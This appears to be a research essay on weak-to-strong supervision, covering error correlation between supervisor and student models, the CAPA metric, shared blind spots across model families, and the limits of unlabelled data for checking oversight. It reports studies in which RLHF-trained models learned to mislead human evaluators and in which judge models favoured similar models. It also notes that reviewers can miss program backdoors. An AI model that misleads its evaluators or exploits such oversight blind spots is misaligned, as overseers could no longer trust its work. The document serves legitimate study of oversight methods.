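The most direct way to separate the views is to hide from the student whatever the supervisor relies on. For example, if a reviewer judges programs mainly from their comments, the student could train on the code with the comments removed. When a teacher has information that the student lacks, researchers call the setup learning using privileged information. *Everything old is new again* (Wang, 2019) shows that encouraging agreement between teacher and student can reduce the number of functions the student has to search through. But this result relies on optimistic assumptions about how accurate such predictors can be, and a student that searches fewer functions can still learn the teacher's mistakes.

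Hiding one view loses little when the views are redundant in Sridharan and Kakade's sense. Tosh and colleagues cite an inequality that bounds the loss. For a label between −1 and 1, the mean squared change in the best prediction after removing a view is at most half the information that view adds, measured in nats. If the comments add 0.02 nats, the mean squared change is at most 0.01.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used a network to estimate when yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013 were taken. With the centre of each picture removed, including the face, a network trained on the full set of labels was off by 6.89 years on average, close to the best results for the task. Hair, clothes and background apparently contained most of the same information as the face. Program comments may be less redundant, because they can state what a program is supposed to do, which the code alone may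 not reveal. Without the comments, a student would sometimes lack the information it needs to recognise a fault.

Even then, the remaining input may reveal what the developer removed. Variable names often repeat what the comments describe, so a pretrained student could partly reconstruct the comments and, with them, the reviewer's mistakes.

Hiding information from the *supervisor* doesn't create independence either if the student still sees everything the supervisor sees. It also makes the labels worse, so the student needs more of them.

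### Human text and human mistakes

People who supervise a language model make many of the mistakes that appear in its pretraining text, and a model supervisor may have learned from that same text. Lee and colleagues' theory suggests that a model predicts how a text continues better if it represents anything that links the beginning to the rest. This includes the author's beliefs, because an article that starts from a medical misconception usually goes on to reason from it. So pretraining should lead a model to represent false beliefs as well as facts, and a supervisor's mistakes may often match beliefs that the student has already learned to recognise. Burns and colleagues' students hadn't learned during pretraining to predict the mistakes of small models, so their experiments don't test this problem.

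Pretraining on human text may also fail to give the student information that people don't have. The bound requires the average of x2 to differ between classes. Suppose x1 is a program and x2 is the discussion that programmers post beneath it. If none of them can recognise a certain kind of backdoor, the discussion looks the same whether or not the program contains one. The model then learns nothing about the backdoor from predicting the discussion, β is zero, and the bound is useless. Crash reports and later security notices could still help, because they also depend on what the program did.

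This difficulty is smaller in existing experiments, where the student may have learned the relevant skill from human-level answers in its pretraining text. The weak labels then only need to indicate which skill to use. These experiments are good evidence that flawed labels can bring out an ability the student already has, but much weaker evidence about tasks for which no one has written down correct answers.

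If a student represents both the truth and the supervisor's opinion, the weak labels favour the opinion, as they favoured the human simulator. The student can still learn the truth if pretraining made it more prominent. To see how much more, suppose a representation has one feature that follows the true label and another that follows the supervisor's opinion. Let T and O be their mean squares, which measure how prominent they are. The two classes are equally common, and the supervisor's error rate is α on both. A linear student minimises its squared error on the weak labels plus λ times the sum of its squared weights. It gives the right answer on the supervisor's mistakes exactly when

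λ × ((1 − 2α)/O − 1/T) > 1 − (1 − 2α)²

With α = 0.20, T = 4 and O = 1, the student corrects every mistake if λ is above about 1.8 and copies them all if it is lower. No penalty is large enough to make the student correct the mistakes unless T/O exceeds 1/(1 − 2α), which is 1.67 here. The same threshold applied to how much more complex a human simulator has to be than the truth.

How prominently a pretrained model represents the property being judged probably varies between tasks. An arithmetic slip affects the later lines that depend on it, so representing the slip helps a model predict the rest of the text. The soundness of an essay's argument may affect the text that follows less than readers' opinion of the essay does. This would fit the small gains that Burns and colleagues found on chatbot preferences, although that task differs from their others in many ways.

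## How correlated supervisor and student errors are in practice

With correct labels, experimenters can count how often a student repeats its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues did this in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They used 22 text classification datasets, chess puzzles in which the model predicts the best first move, and the preference comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

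On the text datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

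### What the first students copied

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. This pattern fits the theories in which a student learns the truth before it learns the errors. Stopping each run at its best point would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap on reward modelling and 15 more on the text datasets, but finding that point requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later derived error bounds that also give a reason to avoid training for too long on weak labels.

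In many cases, the students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. As before, this rules out conditional independence for any supervisor that is right more often than not in each class. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 300 of 1,000 examples and its student on 220, and they share 140 of these mistakes. They disagree on the 160 examples that only the supervisor gets wrong and the 80 that only the student gets wrong, so they agree on 76% of examples, although the supervisor is right on 70%. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to share 66 mistakes.

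More than half of such a student's mistakes are also its supervisor's, which rules out bounded noise too. These students still outperform their supervisors, so neither condition is necessary for a gain. The student in the example corrects 160 of its supervisor's errors and makes 80 new ones.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying with an added *confidence loss*. Instead of fitting the weak label alone, the student fits a mixture:

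target = (1 − w) × weak label + w × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

The weight w rises during early training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered on the text datasets rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student's agreement with the supervisor fell mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. With two labels, this happens exactly when the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training. It reinforces the answers a student already gives, so it depends on pretraining having made those answers good.

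Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, but this may only mean that these particular errors were hard to imitate. To test this, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's label to every prompt. The average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence loss it fell from about 80% to 5%. The tasks and the supervisor's accuracy stayed the same, so this is good causal evidence that the gap recovered depends on whether the student can compute the supervisor's mistakes from its view. In another test, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as a real supervisor's. The student became substantially more accurate than these labels, as the theory of independent errors predicts.

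The results on the student's representation are more encouraging. A linear classifier trained with correct labels on the student's original representation averaged 72% accuracy. After the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Training on flawed labels can therefore make correct answers easier to extract from the student's representation, even when the student's own answers repeat errors from those labels. On reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the answers, without any preference labels, increased the share of the performance gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

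Theories based on expansion suggest that a student should also benefit from giving the same answer to an example and its paraphrases. Burns and colleagues added a penalty for inconsistent answers and found no improvement on a selection of text datasets. They didn't tune the method carefully, so this is only weak evidence against these theories.

Pretraining text may have contained answers to many of these tasks, but the gains don't depend entirely on that. Burns and colleagues also used AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label photographs for a model that had never seen a class label. A linear classifier trained on that model's representations reached 64.2% accuracy with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones.

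The AI-designed methods mentioned earlier have since done much better on one chat-preference dataset. Other researchers asked whether they could predict the gain before training from how similar the two models' mistakes are.

### Measuring the overlap

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because accurate models agree often even if their errors are independent. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time. By chance alone, they are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of examples. *Error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, subtracts this chance agreement. For accuracies a₁ and a₂,

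expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If a supervisor is right on 70% of examples, a student is right on 80%, and their errors are independent, both are right on 56% and both wrong on 6%, so they agree on 62%. If they are instead both wrong on 12%, they are both right on 62% and agree on 74%. Error consistency is then (0.74 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.32. The excess agreement of 0.12 is twice the error covariance κ. *More Accurate, Less Human* derives this identity in general, and it implies that error consistency is a rescaled κ.

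In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues refine this measure into *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement*, or CAPA. It treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that models assign to each option instead of only their top answers. The observed agreement becomes the average, over all questions, of

sum over options of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

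For the expected agreement, let a₁ and a₂ now be the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. With m options per question,

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

and CAPA then follows from the same ratio as error consistency. If the two models above answer questions with four options and are always certain, their expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.06/3, or 58%. If they choose the same wrong answer on 9% of questions, CAPA is 0.13/0.42, or 0.31. If they do so on only 4%, it is 0.19. Error consistency is 0.32 in both cases. With two options and no probabilities, the two measures are identical.

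CAPA's formula assumes that independent models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If nearly everyone finds the same wrong option plausible, the formula counts the resulting agreement as similarity between the models.

A CAPA of zero means that errors are independent on average over a test set, which is much less than the theorems require. Suppose two models each misjudge 100 of 500 unsafe programs and 100 of 500 safe ones, and they share 40 mistakes on unsafe programs and none on safe ones. If errors were independent over all 1,000 programs, we would also expect 40 shared mistakes, so CAPA is zero. But if errors were independent within each class, we would expect only 20 shared mistakes on unsafe programs, half the actual number. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes the same problem in committees of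 AI reviewers, where pooled agreement mixes the correlations for good and bad items in proportions that depend on the test set.

CAPA also compares the supervisor with only one existing model, while the independence theorem concerns *every* function the student might learn.

### Similarity and the gain from training

Goel and colleagues tested whether CAPA predicts the gain from weak-to-strong training. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the text datasets that Burns and colleagues had used. They measured CAPA between supervisor and student before training the student on weak labels with the confidence loss.

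Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. The correlation between CAPA and the gain was −0.85, but controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models shrank it to −0.35. CAPA alone accounted for 72% of the variation in gains, but it accounted for 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap left unexplained.

Other confounds may remain. Goel and colleagues measured how much the student improved on its own accuracy before training, whereas the theorems compare the student with its supervisor. A student that starts near chance makes errors unlike any other model's and also has much room to improve. The 180 training runs also reused the same seven models and 15 datasets, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The researchers say they have established only a correlation, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar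 to another without harming its abilities.

Students started at an average accuracy of 75.1%, below the supervisors' 79.2%, because the supervisors had already trained on the tasks. Training on weak labels raised the students to 82.5%, compared with 86.3% for copies trained on correct labels. On examples that the supervisor got wrong and the correctly trained copy got right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time, so it corrected most of the mistakes it could correct. On examples that the supervisor got right and the correctly trained copy got wrong, it was right 42.2% of the time, so some of the improvement came from knowledge that the supervisor had and the copy lacked. A student that combined both models' correct answers would reach 89.2%, so the usual ceiling, the copy's 86.3%, is too low.

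Similarity also affects supervisors that grade a model's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. A supervisor's error rate α may therefore depend on which student produced the work, and a rate measured on one student's answers may be too low for a student more similar to the supervisor.

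The researchers then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. On two collections of difficult questions, more accurate models had more similar errors. Harder questions accounted for little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This trend and the finding that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes could both be true, because Burns and colleagues held the supervisor fixed and enlarged the student, while this comparison matched models of similar ability. If so, weak-to-strong training would become harder as the supervisor approaches the student's ability.

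### Whether different developers make different mistakes

A developer could try to reduce the overlap by choosing a supervisor from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how much this helps in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% for random choices, and 60% of the time on the second, compared with 33%.

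Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 7 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 2 points more often on the second. A shared architecture added 8 points on the first. More accurate models agreed more even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. Their measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it can't be used to calculate κ, but it does show that the mistakes aren't spread randomly and evenly over the options.

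Three studies measured how strongly models' errors correlate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on mixed questions and on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used 15 open models and trained *probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, to judge whether claims were true.

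| Study | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, averaging probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Using models from different families lowers the correlation in every row, but never to near zero. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

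Gorbett and colleagues come closest to measuring the quantity in the theorems, because they measured errors within one true class, the false claims. They adjusted the models' ordinary yes-or-no answers to remove a bias towards "yes". Each model then accepted roughly 30% of false claims, and two models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were independent. That makes κ 0.04. In the earlier example, where α was 0.30 and the weak error 0.32, a κ of this size raises the student's true error from 5% to 25%. Neither model in these pairs had trained on the other's labels, and such training would probably increase the overlap.

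The probe results are evidence on whether a pretrained representation can serve as a second view. The probes accepted fewer false claims than the models' outputs did, but their errors were at least as correlated, so reading the representation improved accuracy without making errors more independent. For logistic probes, part of the correlation came from training both probes in a pair on the same examples, but using separate examples lowered it by only about 0.04.

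Pairing models from different families also barely changed the number of shared mistakes. It reduced the share of false claims that both probes accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. Some of the models that appeared only in cross-family pairs were less accurate, which hid part of the benefit. Correcting for this still gave a reduction of at most about one percentage point. A less similar supervisor can lose this advantage by being slightly less accurate.

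Sometimes every available model fails on the same problem. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on 17 problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs would predict. Choosing a different supervisor from the pool can't help on such problems, because every supervisor in it is wrong. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly when the format was multiple choice, but all the models failed on 10 when they had to write their own answers. Since most studies of correlated errors use multiple-choice questions, they may underestimate how often models fail together in open-ended work.

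Other differences between models may predict overlap in their errors better than who developed them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a standard compression program could exploit similarities between two models' answers to the same open-ended prompts. Among 38 models, pairs whose answers had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The effect was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict fewer shared errors after controlling for this structural difference.

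In an exception to the general pattern, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks, although the two were the most similar pair in Kohli's panel. With so few tasks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.36. Even so, the contrast suggests that a pair's similarity on one task is a poor guide to its similarity on another.

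Artefacts can also produce correlated errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters and depended on a single small model.

Kohli estimated shared difficulty from human disagreement and found that it explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall relative to independent voting on the main dataset. Shared difficulty still violates conditional independence, because that assumption holds only the true label fixed, but a bounded-noise assumption may allow it.

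### Human supervisors

People's mistakes seem to overlap less than models' do. In Kohli's three datasets, which have labels from 100 people for each item, the nine models carried as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while panels drawn from the human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The 0.1 to 0.3 range comes from earlier research on other questions, so this comparison is rough.

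In Kohli's comparison, the correct answer was whatever most of the 100 people chose, so a mistake that most people made counted as correct. The human data therefore give some reason to expect that combining several reviewers will remove individual mistakes, but they can't be used to measure how often most reviewers make the same mistake.

The overlap between the errors of human supervisors and model students is harder to estimate from this research. Kohli's judges disagreed more on items where people also disagreed, with a rank correlation of 0.30. This suggests that people and models find some of the same examples difficult, which would make their errors dependent even if they shared no specific misconceptions.

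Human error rates can also change as a model trains on human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge a model's answers under time limits of, say, 3 to 10 minutes. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

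This is direct evidence for the selection effect that Bowkis and colleagues described. The acceptance rate for wrong answers is the supervisor's α for that class, so an α measured before training can be too low afterwards. The bounded-noise assumption fails if the rate reaches one half for some recognisable kind of wrong answer. The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, and experts with more time might miss fewer errors.

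## Whether the assumptions can be checked without true answers

Researchers have used correct labels whenever they measured how often models share mistakes. If the errors of a supervisor and a student were independent, unlabelled examples would be nearly enough to assess their accuracy, because the rate at which two independent predictors agree limits how often either can be wrong.

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved such a limit for classifiers that use conditionally independent views. The views are connected only through the true label, so if the classifiers agree much more often than chance, both must carry a lot of information about that label. Suppose classifier B calls 1,000 examples positive and classifier A agrees on 900 of them. Suppose also that A agrees equally often when B answers negative. The argument has three steps:

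1. A must be right more often than wrong in each class, unless it has the two labels the wrong way round. If A mostly gave the same answer in both classes, it couldn't agree with 90% of B's positives and 90% of B's negatives.
2. On true negatives, A disagrees with B's "positive" more often than it agrees. The surplus of 900 − 100 = 800 agreements must therefore come from true positives, so at least 800 of B's 1,000 positives are correct.
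3. A calls at most 100 of those 800 negative, or 12.5%. By independence, B's answer has no bearing on which positives A gets wrong, so A's error rate on *all* positives is also at most 12.5%.

The full bound adds a sampling term that shrinks as the amount of unlabelled data grows. The bound holds for every pair of classifiers at once, so a developer can search the same data for the pair that agrees most. As in co-training, the developer still needs a few correct labels to tell whether both classifiers have swapped the labels.

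A student that copies its supervisor would do perfectly on this test. The two agree on every example, so the calculated bound is zero, even though the student makes all of the supervisor's mistakes. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that independence is at best approximately true in practice, and they leave bounds that allow for some dependence to future work.

### Estimating accuracy from three predictors

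With two predictors, the developer can measure only one agreement rate but has two unknown accuracies, so the result is only a bound. Adding a third predictor gives three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies. The method goes back to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated the error rates of several observers without an answer key.

Let the true label y be +1 or −1, with both equally common, and let each predictor be equally accurate on both. If f is a predictor's answer, then f × y is +1 when the predictor is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of f × y is the predictor's *edge*:

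edge = 2 × accuracy − 1

Guessing has an edge of 0 and perfection an edge of 1. For predictors A and B, the product of their answers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. Since y² = 1,

f_A × f_B = (f_A × y) × (f_B × y)

If the errors are independent, the average of the right-hand side is the product of the two edges. Writing c_AB for 2 × (agreement rate of A and B) − 1, we get

c_AB = edge_A × edge_B

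and likewise for the other two pairs. Multiplying two of these equations and dividing by the third leaves only A's edge:

edge_A = √(c_AB × c_AC / c_BC)

Suppose A, B and C are right 80%, 70% and 90% of the time, so their edges are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. A and B then agree on 62% of examples, A and C on 74%, and B and C on 66%. A developer who sees only these agreement rates calculates c values of 0.24, 0.48 and 0.32. A's edge is √(0.24 × 0.48 / 0.32) = 0.6, which gives the correct accuracy of 80%. The same calculation recovers the other two accuracies.

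Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extend the idea to any number of classes, unequal error rates and graded losses such as log loss. They use the frequencies of three-answer combinations as well as pairs, so they can recover how common each class is. The number of unlabelled examples they need doesn't grow with the size of the inputs. They note that two views are not enough for an exact answer.

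They tested the method on handwritten-digit images constructed to satisfy the assumption. Each image combined pixels from three randomly chosen pictures of the same digit, which made three independent views. They trained a classifier on these images and changed the brightness of the test images by increasing amounts. Using 10,000 unlabelled test images, they estimated the classifier's loss accurately even when the test images looked very different from the training images. The experiment shows that the estimates work when independence is built into the data, but it gives no reason to expect independence in other data.

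### When all three are wrong together

Now suppose that a tenth of all cases fool all three predictors, and that the predictors behave as before on the rest. They agree on every case in that tenth, so each c becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1. The new values are 0.316, 0.532 and 0.388, and the formula gives A an edge of 0.66.

| Predictor | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
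|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 83% |
| B | 63% | 74% |
| C | 81% | 90% |

A's estimated accuracy has risen by 3 points even though its true accuracy has fallen by 8. The formula attributes all agreement to skill, so shared errors raise every predictor's estimated accuracy.

A better formula wouldn't help, because the unlabelled data would be the same if the three predictors had all been right on that tenth of cases instead of all wrong. Every combination of answers would be exactly as common as before, but the predictors' accuracies would be 82%, 73% and 91%, close to the estimates.

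A fourth predictor, D, makes it possible to test independence, because six agreement rates now depend on only four edges. Under independence,

c_AB × c_CD = c_AC × c_BD = c_AD × c_BC

If D is right 60% of the time on ordinary cases, each product is 0.038 without the blind spot. With it, the products are 0.077, 0.092 and 0.081, so a large enough sample would show that the errors are dependent, but not whether the predictors are right or wrong where they move together. If all four predictors are equally accurate, the products stay equal even with the blind spot, so equal products can't confirm independence.

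Steinhardt and Liang allow the views to depend on each other through hidden subtypes of a class, such as different ways of writing the digit 4, as long as the views are independent within each subtype. Every subtype must also produce a distinguishable pattern of predictions. If every predictor mistakes programs with a certain backdoor for safe ones, those programs produce the same pattern as safe programs, and the extension can't separate them.

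Judges on real panels make the same mistakes. In Kohli's main dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of these, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of similar accuracy. Kohli also tried combining the votes using Dawid and Skene's method and weighting them by accuracy. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

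### What disagreement can prove by itself

Some conclusions need no assumption about independence. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who disagree about a factual question can't both be right. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of researchers each judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers preferred the first answer 5 times, preferred the second 10 times and called 10 pairs ties. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3.

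The counts alone imply that the two judges agreed on at most 4 + 10 + 3 = 17 pairs. On each of the other 8, at least one judge was wrong, so one of them made at least 4 mistakes. If the required accuracy is 90%, at least one judge has failed. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), also by Corrada-Emmanuel, develops this reasoning into an alarm that never goes off falsely. The alarm doesn't identify the judge at fault, and it never goes off when the judges agree completely, because their accuracy could then be anything from 0% to 100%.

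Weak-to-strong training rewards the student for agreeing with its supervisor. A student that learns to copy the supervisor removes the disagreements that might have revealed the supervisor's mistakes.

### Limits that more unlabelled data cannot remove

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, study how many correct labels a learner needs if it already knows exactly how unlabelled examples are distributed. In their simplest case, each example is a number and the label changes at one unknown threshold. Stretching and squeezing the number line can turn any smooth distribution into a uniform one, and a threshold remains a threshold. Clusters in the data therefore don't help the learner find the threshold unless one assumes that clusters and labels are related. For small error rates, knowing the distribution perfectly reduces the number of labels needed by at most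 about half.

The connection between unlabeled data and labels can also mislead a learner when it seems to hold. Ben-David and colleagues describe data from two bell curves of different widths, one for each class. A learner that places the boundary where examples are rarest is wrong 21% of the time, compared with 17% for the best boundary. Ben-David and colleagues count co-training among the approaches whose assumptions are hard to verify.

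Other theorists are more optimistic about unlabelled data. Singh et al. (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, find large classes of problems in which such data help significantly. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, challenge the common belief that unlabelled data only marginally reduce the number of labels needed unless the labels and the data are suitably related. Both sides are asking how many correct labels unlabelled data can save a learner. An overseer with no correct labels has a more basic problem because, as Steinhardt and Liang state, unlabelled data contain no information about the probability of the true label given the input, so an assumption has to supply it.

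Li and Cai show that the missing information can reverse a practical decision. Their example has three independent quantities, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can represent u and z but not v. Two supervisors give the scores

supervisor 1 = 2u + z + v

supervisor 2 = −2u + z − v

In one world the truth is u/2 + v, and in the other it is −u/2 − v. The inputs, the weak labels and any student trained on them are the same in both worlds. The table shows mean squared errors.

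| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

If the truth is u/2 + v, training a student on supervisor 1 increases the error, so a developer should use supervisor 1 directly. If the truth is −u/2 − v, the same training reduces the error by 3. The best mixture of the two supervisors also changes, from weights of 5/8 and 3/8 to weights of 3/8 and 5/8. Without correct labels, any rule for deciding whether the student improves on supervisor 1 must be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. A student trained on correct labels would have an error of only 1 in both worlds, so the example does not depend on unusually bad models.

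The developer could still make a conditional claim about the gain from training on supervisor 1. Let r be an upper limit on the root-mean-square size of the part of the truth that the student can't represent. The gain then lies between 1 − 2r and 1 + 2r. In both worlds r is 1, so the range is −1 to 3, and the gain is −1 in one world and 3 in the other. If r were below 0.5, training would certainly help. But the value of r has to come from outside the unlabelled data.

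For the same reason, comparing supervisors can't reveal an error they all share. When we subtract one supervisor's score from another's, the true score cancels out, and so does any error common to both. Suppose three reviewers give a proof 6, 7 and 8 out of 10. They are nearly right if it deserves a 7 and far too generous if it deserves a 3, but the differences between their scores are the same in both cases. The common error also affects which reviewer to trust. The reviewer who gave a 6 is the most accurate if the proof deserves a 3 and the least accurate if it deserves a 9.

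For three or more supervisors, Li and Cai consider a regression version of conditional independence, which requires each supervisor's error to be uncorrelated with the students trained on the others. Under this condition, unlabelled data determine the best weights except for one number, which correct labels can supply. But unlabelled data can't determine whether training the student helps or, as Li and Cai point out, whether the condition itself holds.

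### Testing expansion

Expansion, the condition that wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, looks easier to test because paraphrases are easy to generate. Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough in principle. The conclusion drawn from the sample can be too optimistic by at most an amount that shrinks with the square root of the sample size and grows with the complexity of the student's hypothesis class.

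However, the test needs the true label of each example in their sample, both to separate the supervisor's mistakes from its correct answers and to determine where the student is right. A developer who had these labels could count the student's errors directly. Lang and colleagues say the test is meant to provide evidence that the theory describes real data, and they don't propose it as part of a training method.

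The test is also hard to compute. Expansion has to hold for every relevant set of examples, and 40 groups of reviews already form about a trillion sets. Deciding exactly whether every subset expands is *coNP-complete*. A set that fails to expand is quick to verify once found, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Restricting the test to sets that the student's hypothesis class can produce might make it easier, but Lang and colleagues leave that question open.

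A developer can test one consequence of expansion without true labels. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20% of each class, c is 0.8, and the student's hypothesis class contains a function that is right and stable everywhere. Expansion then requires more than 80% of the mislabelled examples to have a correctly labelled neighbour, so over 16% of all labelled examples must have a neighbour with the opposite weak label. If a thorough search finds such conflicts for only 5% of them, expansion is too weak. Finding many conflicts is less conclusive, because even if the paraphrases preserve meaning, so that every conflict contains at least one supervisor mistake, the developer can't tell which label is wrong or how many mistakes have no conflicting neighbour.

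### What a few clean labels can do

A small number of clean labels can expose a blind spot that unlimited unlabelled data leave hidden, especially if the developer chooses the examples well. For example, the three predictors had estimated accuracies of 83%, 74% and 90%. If these estimates and the independence assumption were right, the predictors would be correct in about 99% of the cases where they all agree, but they are correct in only 81%. If the developer had clean labels for 50 such cases, they would expect at most one mistake and would find about nine.

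Checking whether a student beats its supervisor also takes few labels, because only their disagreements matter. Of the 1,000 film reviews in the example, the student disagreed with the weak label on 150 and was right on 120 of those. If the developer got clean labels for 50 of the disagreements, the student would be right on about 40. A student no better than its supervisor would get that many right less than once in 10,000 trials. If the developer instead labelled 50 reviews chosen at random, only seven or eight would be disagreements.

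One objection to testing the assumptions is that the developer could use the same labels to measure the student's accuracy directly, which is also more precise. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 30% of examples and the student on 20%. With 400 clean labels, the developer can estimate the student's error rate to within about 4 percentage points. With the same labels, the developer can estimate the error covariance κ to within about 0.02, which corresponds to about 10 points of student error in the earlier identity.

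The objection is right wherever the clean labels represent the examples that matter, but clean labels can still help a developer decide how to train. Li and Cai calculate that when a developer uses n clean labels to choose how to weight m supervisors, the excess error over the best mixture is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, however many features the student has. Weighting four supervisors means estimating at most three numbers, while fitting a linear layer on 4,096 features means estimating 4,096. The number of labels needed to decide whether the student beats its supervisor is proportional to 1/gain², so detecting half the gain takes four times as many labels.

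Once clean labels are plentiful, the weak ones lose their value. In Li and Cai's Gaussian model, the advantage of choosing among weakly trained students ends at roughly

n = noise variance × (d_eff − d) / remaining error

Here d_eff is the effective number of directions the truth occupies in the student's representation, d is the number of unknowns in the choice of weights, and the remaining error is the error of the best mixture. If the noise variance is 1, d_eff is 200, d is 3 and the remaining error is 0.1, the advantage ends at about 2,000 clean labels. With more than that, a developer may do better by training on the clean labels alone.

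Weak judgments can also reduce the number of clean labels an evaluation needs. The developer lets a model judge grade many answers, uses the clean labels to estimate the grades' average error, and subtracts it. According to Kohli's summary of *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024), no such correction can reduce the number of clean labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. Weak-to-strong oversight usually meets that condition, so 200 clean labels plus any number of weak judgments are worth at most 400 clean labels. In the paper's experiments, the actual reduction was even smaller.

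Randomly chosen clean labels also miss rare problems. If one program in 1,000 contains a certain kind of backdoor, a random sample of 300 programs has a 74% chance of containing none.

### From tasks people can check to tasks they can't

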